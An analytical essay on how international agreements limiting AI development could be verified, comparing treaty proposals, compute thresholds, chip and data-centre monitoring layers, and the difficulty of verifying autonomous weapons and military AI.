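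Most of the proposals below try to control hardware rather than AI models. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of how far governments can control the spread of models, which is a fair warning but applies less to hardware. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" for AI and holds that the competition is an industrial one over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. Counting AI systems as if they were warheads would indeed make little sense, but many treaty drafts partly avoid this objection because they would count and cap compute and chip factories instead.

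The Foreign Affairs essay also disputes that the nuclear system has been a success. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. These four cases count against the nuclear order as a whole more than against its inspectors, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. North Korea did join, and in 1992 inspectors detected that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

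Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, takes the other side in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, which points out that governments keep civilian nuclear technology under an elaborate international regime but leave AI companies almost unregulated. His argument that AI needs strict rules is compatible with the critics' view that such rules would be hard to check, because AI could be as dangerous as he fears and still be much harder to track than plutonium.

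The UN has not created an AI agency, and its High-level Advisory Body on AI chose not to recommend one yet in its final report of September 2024. The body wrote that states might have to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The General Assembly has since set up a 40-member scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military AI. The panel assesses existing research and has no right to enter data centres or demand companies' records.

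### Certifying whole countries

An international body could check governments, which would in turn check companies. According to the Foreign Affairs essay in Minval, Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could own powerful chips. Someone would have to judge whether each state's regulation is good enough.

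In 2023, Robert Trager, who later co-wrote the Oxford study of verification, and a group of colleagues proposed a system for making that judgment. Each government would supervise its civilian AI developers according to an agreed minimum standard, and an international organisation would audit the government. Countries that passed the audit would refuse imports that rely on AI from countries that had not passed, and would deny those countries advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals made since 2023, reports that Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

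Civil aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities without inspecting every foreign aircraft. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the agency restored the rating more than two years later.

Auditors in such a scheme would read laws, question regulators and check whether the regulators used their powers. The scheme would need few auditors, because national authorities would do the detailed inspection and could search premises or punish companies in ways that no foreign inspector can. But a government that breaks the rules itself is unlikely to report the breach. Trager and colleagues confined their scheme to civilian AI, which makes it more realistic but leaves out the military programmes that rivals worry about most. Even for civilian AI, a poor audit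 would let a country with good laws but a weak regulator keep its access to chips, which would give careless developers a reason to move there.

### A joint laboratory and its secret rivals

Several proposals would have countries build the most powerful models together. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to develop all models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at all kinds of mental work.) Tolga Bilge's draft treaty gives this role to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models trained with 10²³ FLOP or more, and bans all training beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues that sets limits by level of risk instead of FLOP.

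Verification inside the laboratory would be fairly easy, since American and Chinese staff could see each other's work every day. Making the laboratory exclusive would also make activity elsewhere easier to judge, because any training run above the threshold outside it would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The argument dates from 1946, when American advisers proposed that an international authority should own all dangerous nuclear plants. Inspectors would then not have to work out whether a national plant of this kind served peaceful purposes, because simply having one would be a breach.

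The plan's greatest weakness is that someone would still have to find that run. Honest members would have closed their own projects and sent their best researchers to the joint one. A member with a secret project could learn from the shared work and then train a stronger model at home. If the other members failed to detect it, the joint laboratory would have helped the violator and held back everyone else. The Soviet government rejected the plan the United States presented to the UN in 1946, partly because the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still held their bombs. A country that trails in AI might similarly object to joining before the leader had handed over its models.

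### Deciding whether a model is too dangerous

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025, would allow large training runs unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. Auditors would check the models, theft protection and risk management of developers above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

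The threshold in this treaty determines only whom to audit. The auditors must then judge how dangerous a model is, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations, the tests used for this purpose, as an immature science. Slightly rewording a question can change the results, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

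Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of some dangerous task is probably safe with respect to that task, while a model which passes may still be harmless. Answering exam questions about biology, for instance, doesn't show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would first identify what evidence would persuade politicians to pause development, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and then design tests around it. Such results might also convince a foreign government, but the trials are slow, and the developer would have to wait for them to finish.

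Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. A model with unclear evidence would then have to wait, whereas it could go ahead if the institutes had to prove it dangerous. Under either rule, an American company that had to stop would wonder whether Chinese auditors had judged a similar result more leniently, so each side would want to check the other's judgment as well as its data centres. Scholefield and colleagues' early 2025 list of institutes did not include a Chinese one, so the network would also need a Chinese member whose findings the US government was willing to believe.

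The Conditional AI Safety Treaty could fail without anyone cheating, because an auditor might clear a dangerous model if the test missed the danger. Even a complete and accurate record of every training run would not prevent this error.

### Limits on training and research

With a fixed limit on training compute, inspectors don't have to make such judgments, but the level of the limit determines which developers they have to watch. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI required reports above 10²⁶. Treaty drafts usually set lower limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite figures from 10²¹, in a draft by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI.

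A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days. A thousand such chips would need almost four months to reach 10²⁵. A limit of 10²¹ FLOP would therefore make anyone with one advanced chip a possible violator, while a limit of 10²⁵ would concern only large installations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published one of the most detailed drafts in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules:

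- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs are free of both.

The upper limit is strict enough to prohibit repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider setting the limit too high a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

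A council that at first includes only the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Governments would move these chips into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors would then have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. The draft agreement also supports each government's own efforts to verify the other's compliance, so neither would have to trust the technical body's findings.

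Checking only the United States and China would not be enough, because other countries could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and would offer incentives to willing states and put pressure on the others. This would also mean checking many more places.

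Even perfect control of chips would not stop algorithms from improving. The draft therefore forbids research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors cannot count ideas as they can chips, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources to learn what researchers are working on. Even the researchers may be unsure whether their work is a forbidden improvement or ordinary computer science. If inspectors miss a major discovery, models can become steadily more dangerous even while every declared run stays below 10²⁴ FLOP.

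The limits above also assume that today's models are safe enough for people to keep using. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, considers the case where catastrophically dangerous models already exist. Inspectors would have to detect forbidden uses, such as developing biological weapons or automating AI research, or verify that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor any small cluster of chips capable of running a dangerous model. An agreement reached this late must therefore cover many small computations in addition to the few enormous ones that an earlier agreement could concentrate on.

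Time is also a problem for Plan A, a five-year pause proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that if both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier of AI capability sooner, even if neither side has gained a lead.

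If matching the frontier takes 10²⁷ FLOP and a violator can secretly use 100,000 chips of the speed assumed above, the violator needs about four months. If its stock of chips grows fourfold during the pause and it diverts the same share, it needs about one month. Under the same rule and with the same methods, inspectors who were quick enough when the agreement began would then discover the project after it had finished.

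### From data centres to chip factories

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" to stop that growth. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a chip restricts certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also set it up to run only models that had passed safety standards.

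In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday mention chips with an approved model built permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes out. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

Once the older chips had gone out of use, inspectors would have much less need to know what a data centre was computing, because a building full of inference-only chips could not practically train a rival to the best existing models. The main checks would take place at the chip factories, which are few and depend on even fewer suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

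For some years inspectors would have to do both jobs, counting the existing chips that can train models and verifying that those still in use were not training new ones. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and another co-author, told Nautilus that most owners leave long paper trails because they claim tax deductions for the chips. He also argued that a violation large enough to matter would be hard to disguise. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The tax argument applies best to companies, since a government hiding its own chips would not need a deduction.

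Factory inspectors would have to know how many chips each factory makes and what each chip can do. That would probably mean showing foreigners designs that companies and governments guard closely. China is trying to build a complete chip industry of its own because the United States and its allies have cut it off from parts of theirs. Chinese officials might well regard American inspectors in those plants as spies, and American officials would worry about Chinese inspectors at Nvidia's suppliers.

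Verification failures could last longer than under a limit on training runs, because a hidden factory could supply training chips month after month, while a hidden run produces one model. Chips left out of the census would also become more useful over time, since better algorithms would let a violator do more with each of them. In the version of their essay published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census and that chip production would need strict monitoring.

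They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could keep using training-capable chips for declared and open work. The preserves would reduce the harm a long pause would do to science. But inspectors would have to watch every computation there, whereas inference-only chips would make this unnecessary elsewhere.

### Watching people at work

Some rules place few limits on hardware. A government might let companies keep all their chips but forbid them from using AI systems to do AI research autonomously. Counting chips would not reveal whether a company obeyed, because human researchers and AI agents can run experiments on the same chips.

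AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into the leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also use the companies' own monitoring systems to check compliance with detailed restrictions on automated research or on post-training, the later stages of refining a model. Each government would in effect see nearly everything its rival's companies were doing.

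Inspectors would learn much more this way than by measuring a data centre's computation, and they could start without waiting for new kinds of chips. But they would see only the companies they entered, so an agreement would also need a way to find secret sites, such as military laboratories. If that search failed, each government would have opened its leading companies to a rival that was doing its most important work elsewhere.

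Rules about military AI depend on what happens inside a chain of command. In September 2026, two participants in a US–Chinese expert dialogue published recommendations ahead of Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI, acting on its own, to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a common definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term for different levels of automation.

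The victim of a cyberattack can often see that something has entered its network. To know whether the attacker broke Sisson's rule, it would also have to learn whether a person ordered the attack. Evidence of that is in military records that neither side would show the other, so the victim would have to rely on intelligence and the attacker's own account. Jiang's proposed military hotline would at least give the attacker a chance to explain. If the victim wrongly concluded that its rival had ordered the attack, it might retaliate within minutes, too soon for a later correction to help much.

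War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the official dialogue and incident channel that followed as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and have no verification mechanism.

### The proposals side by side

Most proposals cover known sites more thoroughly than hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026, before the hardwired pause appeared. Seven of the eight provide for on-site inspectors. Six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors to chip factories. Two include no measures for finding hidden capacity. Without such measures, a limit on training would mainly bind countries that declare their data centres honestly.

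| Proposal | Rule | Who checks | What they must observe | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Large AI projects meet safety standards | International inspectors | Declared systems and chips, and any undeclared ones | Hidden projects escape the standards |
| Certification of countries | Governments regulate civilian developers | International auditors | Laws and how regulators apply them | Lax countries keep access to chips |
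| Joint laboratory | Only the laboratory trains the largest models | Member states | Large runs anywhere else | A member uses shared work to get ahead |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Development pauses if risk is unacceptable | Network of AI safety institutes | Size of runs, dangers of models, security and management | A dangerous model goes ahead |
| MIRI agreement | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits on research | Technical body, plus each government | Chips, computations and researchers' work | Capabilities advance toward superintelligence |
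| Plan A | Five-year pause, with training only in audited clusters | Inspectors | Declared chips, data centres and research | A secret project overtakes the paused ones |
| Hardwired pause | Factories make only inference chips | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Factories, chip designs and existing stocks | A violator builds up training capacity |
| Inspectors in AI companies | Detailed limits, such as on automated research | American and Chinese inspectors | Messages, code, work logs and chip use | Forbidden research continues out of sight |
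| US–Chinese experts' red lines | Humans decide on the gravest attacks | Each government, by its own means | Who gave the order | A government mistakes an accident for an attack |

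## Which AI activities can be observed

The proposed agreements would have inspectors observe very different things, from chip factories to orders given inside an army. Harack and colleagues use "verifiability" to mean the extent to which the states in an agreement can determine whether the others are complying. It depends on the rule as much as on the technology. For example, satellites could help check a ban on large new data centres, but not a ban on training certain models in existing ones.

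### Silos, fermenters and data centres

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and arms control has to limit some of these while leaving the rest alone. Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difficulty of doing this to two properties of a technology in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of modern weapon technologies.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden military activity from a permitted civilian one. Warships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships because they have heavy guns and armour. Distinguishability also depends on whether the military and civilian versions follow different development paths, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other.

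Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Long-range rockets have a few important uses, while aircraft have many. An inspector who examines a widely used technology will also see secrets unrelated to the agreement, and governments fear exposing them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Aircraft, warships: agreements with limited inspections or none |
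| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: talks but no agreement |

The history of rockets shows how much it can matter whether military and civilian technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check from space. Some scholars give more credit to better satellites. Both changes probably helped, since sharper satellite photographs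 are of limited use if missiles and space rockets look alike.

Biotechnology is at the other extreme and is hard to inspect. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors could learn trade secrets from the factory around it.

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they put AI in it. Military AI will probably look just like civilian AI from the outside, with any difference hidden in the code. AI is also spreading into so many other systems that governments will hesitate to show it to anyone. They expect these problems to defeat attempts to control military AI even if rivals see a benefit in restraint.

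That forecast goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their data cover 24 technologies and exclude those that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. Only five cases fall in the dead zone. They count one of these, motor vehicles, as strong support for the theory, although few governments probably wanted a treaty limiting them.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is more hopeful about one part of AI, the large computing installations behind frontier models. He places them between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be verified. The installations are large enough to find, but the same chips may serve ordinary research, commercial products and military programmes.

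Vaynman and Volpe classify the software inside military systems, which nobody can see, while Daley classifies the buildings where companies train models. A treaty on training could therefore be feasible even if a treaty on AI in weapons is not.

Distinguishability can also change, as it did for rockets, and an agreement could deliberately increase it. If factories made only chips that run existing models, as supporters of a hardwired pause propose, a building full of chips that can train new models would stand out much as a missile silo does. Integration is harder to reduce. Governments accepted inspectors in nuclear plants partly because inspectors can learn little about tanks or aircraft from a reactor, but AI is becoming more integrated every year.

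### What the Oxford study found

Harack and colleagues examined a wide range of possible AI agreements in July 2025 and estimated which of them states could verify. To keep their conclusions from depending on good luck, they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to check small sites as well as large ones.
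- Algorithms may improve quickly, so the same amount of compute will produce much more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may need to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The assumptions about technology and secrecy are pessimistic, so a scheme that works under them should also work under easier conditions. But the hopeful parts of the forecast still depend on governments deciding to build the system.

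The study sorts agreements into five types, in which states transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a common goal, prepare for emergencies, or regulate how they develop and use AI. Harack and colleagues split the last type in two because rules on data centres and rules on weapons pose very different problems.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
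|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

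Sharing has political limits. A government that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but it has to accept some risk that the recipient will use them against its interests. Pooling is easier because members of a joint institution can see what it does with their contributions. Harack and colleagues cite the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put two industries essential to war under common authority.

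The most important change in the table is on data-centre computations, since almost every proposal to slow or limit AI development depends on them. Today a state has no reliable way to show a rival that its computations followed a rule. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose devices in data centres to record evidence of what the chips did. A neutral facility that both sides have inspected would then test that evidence against the rules.

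How long this would take depends partly on where the devices go. Building new functions into AI chips would require help from firms such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would then take several years to replace enough of the old ones. Separate devices, attached for example to the cables between chips, might be ready after several months of focused work. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together or test each other's.

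Human inspectors couldn't keep checking every chip, because there are already millions. Harack and colleagues would still have inspectors approve the equipment when a data centre joins the system, return after repairs or when the other side raises a suspicion, and make random visits.

The view that data centres can be observed is an expert judgment, and nobody has tested a system for doing so across a country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) gives it some support. The paper compares the problem with the record of nuclear treaties and concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that states managed in the nuclear case. It recommends, among other preparations, starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly. This seems wise, because a government that waits for a perfect design will have no inspectors,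 contracts or habits of cooperation when it suddenly wants an agreement.

Harack and colleagues also answer Vaynman and Volpe directly, objecting that earlier pessimists did not examine technology that could show compliance while keeping other information private. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately held monitoring technology constant to isolate the effect of what is being monitored. Their theory therefore leaves room for better tools, but it does not establish whether those tools will be good enough.

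### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look more closely at how the parts of a verification system would fit together. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and divide the verifier's job into four questions:

- Did the declared models and their outputs come about in the way their owner claims?
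- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require?
- Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
- Are there hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

The UN's scientific advisers observe in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that the EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their systems, but that these reports do not replace outside oversight. Baker and colleagues suggest six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

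| Layer | What it contributes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their own work | The verifier may not trust the chip's supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much work the chips did | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
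| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Results depend on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information without consent | Third parties can't easily check it |

Independent layers help because a violator has to escape all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 40% chance of detecting a large violation in time. One layer alone would be too weak to deter much. If the six succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the violation is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so the system would detect it about 95% of the time. That would be enough even in the earlier example, where a lasting military lead raised the required chance of detection to 90%.

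The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness. If all six relied on the same company's chips and those chips had a flaw, six layers might be little better than one. This is why Baker and colleagues choose such different kinds of evidence. A power meter can work even if the AI chips are not secure, and an employee can report a violation even if both the chips and the meter fail.

The layers' independence is harder to assume at hidden sites. Baker and colleagues intend each layer, when complete, to include some means of looking for undeclared chips. But a tap or a meter measures only the building where it is installed. If the three technical layers contributed nothing at an undeclared site, the other three would catch the violation about 78% of the time in the same example. A state that invested only in technical devices would therefore be weakest on the fourth question.

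Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they warn that a violator could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They broadly agree with the Oxford study, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, helped write both, so the agreement is somewhat less reassuring than it looks.

### The tools in late 2026

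The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready. A government could start a whistleblower programme without new technology, and intelligence agencies already collect information about foreign AI projects. Some security features are also common in leading chips, though chipmakers developed them mainly to protect customers' data.

Network taps and sensors are still being prototyped and piloted. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how taps could record data moving between chips, with the system storing a short digital fingerprint of each record. Any change to a record would change its fingerprint, so the owner can keep the data private at first and still show later that the records have not been altered. The verifier then picks records at random, and a computer cut off from all networks tests whether they match the declared work.

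Random sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1% of the recorded pieces of work broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This probability is nearly the same whether the data centre's chips did a million pieces of work or a billion.

Amodo is building a verification pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with recomputation, which means running recorded work again and comparing the results. A model can give slightly different results when it runs twice on the same input, so an honest data centre could fail a check that required a perfect match. The pilot therefore uses DiFR, a method that measures how far a model's outputs diverge from those of a trusted copy.

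The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the verification mechanisms there to find their weaknesses. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This independence is valuable because the firms developing the mechanisms have an interest in showing that they work.

Both projects are still small. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, while training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000. Scaling up to that level would require making and installing thousands of taps. In a US–China agreement, engineers on each side would also have to convince themselves that the other side's taps could be trusted. Amodo's account of the two projects, from the summer of 2026, describes equipment and methods but gives no measurements of how well they detect violations.

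The US–China paper that the Safe AI Forum published in November gives a more recent view, and researchers from both countries wrote it. Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

- Oversight-based verification would, on the natural reading of the term, rely on people such as inspectors and auditors who examine records and ask questions.
- Proof-based verification would rely on evidence that a rival can test for itself, as when it reruns recorded work.
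- Infrastructure-based verification would rely on the chips, cables and buildings, for example through equipment that logs or restricts what a data centre can do.

Auditors, proofs and monitoring equipment fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. An auditor can notice something that a device's designers did not foresee, but cannot follow billions of calculations. A proof can establish whether a particular computation took place as declared, but cannot reveal undeclared ones. Equipment can monitor activity continuously if both sides trust whoever built it.

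Shih and colleagues write that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a similar case in 2026. It urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and it urged countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together. The five-year timeline in the Oxford table depends on serious effort, and a few pilots fall well short of that, so counting the five years from 2025 would be a mistake.

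David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China in September, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The Oxford study agrees that governments can't currently verify each other's training runs. Sacks's statement is much less convincing as a claim that verification is impossible, because the main obstacles for data centres appear to be unsolved engineering problems, several of which have plausible solutions.

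### What compute does not reveal

Even a finished verification system would observe computation, but the people who want AI agreements mostly worry about what models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that limits on training compute are a proxy. An ideal agreement might instead allow a model only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, but AI safety is not yet understood well enough to base rules on safety cases.

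The proxy can weaken if training becomes smaller or more dispersed. Daley distinguishes detecting a secret cluster from adding up and attributing work spread over several companies or countries. Inspectors could know about every building involved and still fail to see that the work belonged to one project. The Oxford study's assumptions allow for dispersed training, but Baker and colleagues' layers are meant for computing on the scale of thousands of chips.

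Better algorithms make this limit more serious. If improved methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years. Training it in 100 days on chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would require nearly 12,000 chips today but only about 360 after five years. If governments spent those five years building a system to monitor large installations, a dangerous run could fit into a small one by the time they finished. An agreement could lower its threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, including some that do ordinary research.

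A model can also become more capable without a new training run. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more compute. Daley accepts that monitoring training compute makes sense for now, because a large run is a visible industrial event that can produce evidence before the model is finished. He doubts that this will remain true, partly because models can gain capability from compute used at inference.

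Inference is harder to monitor than training. Harack and colleagues note that people use models in many places and for many purposes, often with private data, and that fairly little use might be enough to help someone make a weapon. Random sampling works well for detecting violations that take up a noticeable share of a data centre's work, but poorly for rare ones. If one query in a billion is dangerous, a random check of a million queries has only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Checking every query would be impractical because most existing methods of checking inference are many times slower than inference.

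Fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, also takes little compute. Harack and colleagues think fine-tuning would be nearly impossible to govern fully once many people have copies of a model. For a model that anyone can download, an agreement would have to be in place before the model is published.

Research leaves the least physical evidence, so Scher and colleagues would police it through interviews and whistleblowers. Testing a new training method requires chips, but the experiments may be small and look like ordinary work. A pause that covers research would therefore be much harder to verify than one that covers only large training runs.

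### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, but the United States and Russia have resisted making the rules legally binding.

Autonomous weapons have nearly every feature that makes verification hard. Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a human to approve each attack. Autonomous weapons are also mobile and secret, and they may run their AI on board, which would leave no data centre to monitor. For these reasons, the rating for weapons in the Oxford table rises only from "very limited" to "limited", even after five years of effort.

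Harack and colleagues consider several things a state could try to prove about its weapons. It could let a neutral inspector examine a weapon to confirm that the AI has no access to the firing mechanism, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. Either inspection would provide definite evidence about the hardware, but the inspector would probably learn a lot about the weapon as well. Armed forces would be reluctant to allow this for one drone, let alone thousands.

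A state could also show inspectors that a weapon contains an approved AI model, but this would only establish what the weapon contained on the day of the inspection. Modern weapons receive software updates, sometimes often, and an update could change the model. A treaty that banned updates would also stop an army from fixing faults, including those that endanger civilians.

The most promising idea is probably a sealed record. Each weapon would log its important actions, and a neutral body would examine the logs later, perhaps only after a war. The delay makes disclosure easier to accept because the information is less useful to an enemy by then. But a weapon on patrol for months might produce more data than it can store, and the other side would need to know that the records were genuine. The records could help establish responsibility after a war, but they would do little to reassure a government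 that suspected cheating during the war, because nobody would read them until the fighting was over.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in the dead zone, governments should regulate behaviour that others can observe and put less effort into limiting what states possess. This has some appeal for autonomous weapons, because a ban on attacking hospitals applies whoever or whatever chose the target, and the damage is visible. But they acknowledge that other states can respond only after the harm is done. The approach also helps little with a rule that a human must choose the target, because the damage looks the same whether an officer or a program chose it.

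International discussion has been moving toward softer measures, according to Harack and colleagues. Governments set and publish their own procedures for keeping people in control of weapons, but outsiders learn very little about how the armed forces apply them. If the governments in the Geneva talks want something more verifiable, they could start by restricting activities that others can observe, for example by limiting where large unmanned ships may patrol. Such restrictions could reduce the risk of an accidental clash, but they would leave the software on board unregulated.

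## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

An inspector who opens a missile to count its warheads also learns how it is built, and one who checks what a data centre computed may learn how a rival trains its models. Information that proves compliance can therefore also help a rival, a problem known as the transparency–security tradeoff. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

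### Too little monitoring and too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less money, so it is odd that they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states are unwilling to remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

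The model has two states, a verifier and a prover, in a dispute over something such as territory. In each period, the verifier either offers a division of what is at stake or acts against the prover through war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The prover decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Without an agreement, the prover tries to arm because new weapons would force the verifier to make better offers later. Under an agreement, the prover forgoes the weapons in return for a better offer now, and both sides avoid the expense and damage of an arms race or war.

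Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can work or fail. It leaves out the model's discounting of future gains. In peace, the two states have 100 to divide. In a conflict, the verifier would get 65, the prover would get 15, and 20 would be lost. The prover would get 75 instead if it had managed to arm first. A secret attempt to arm reduces the prover's payoff by 2 and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the verifier can react.

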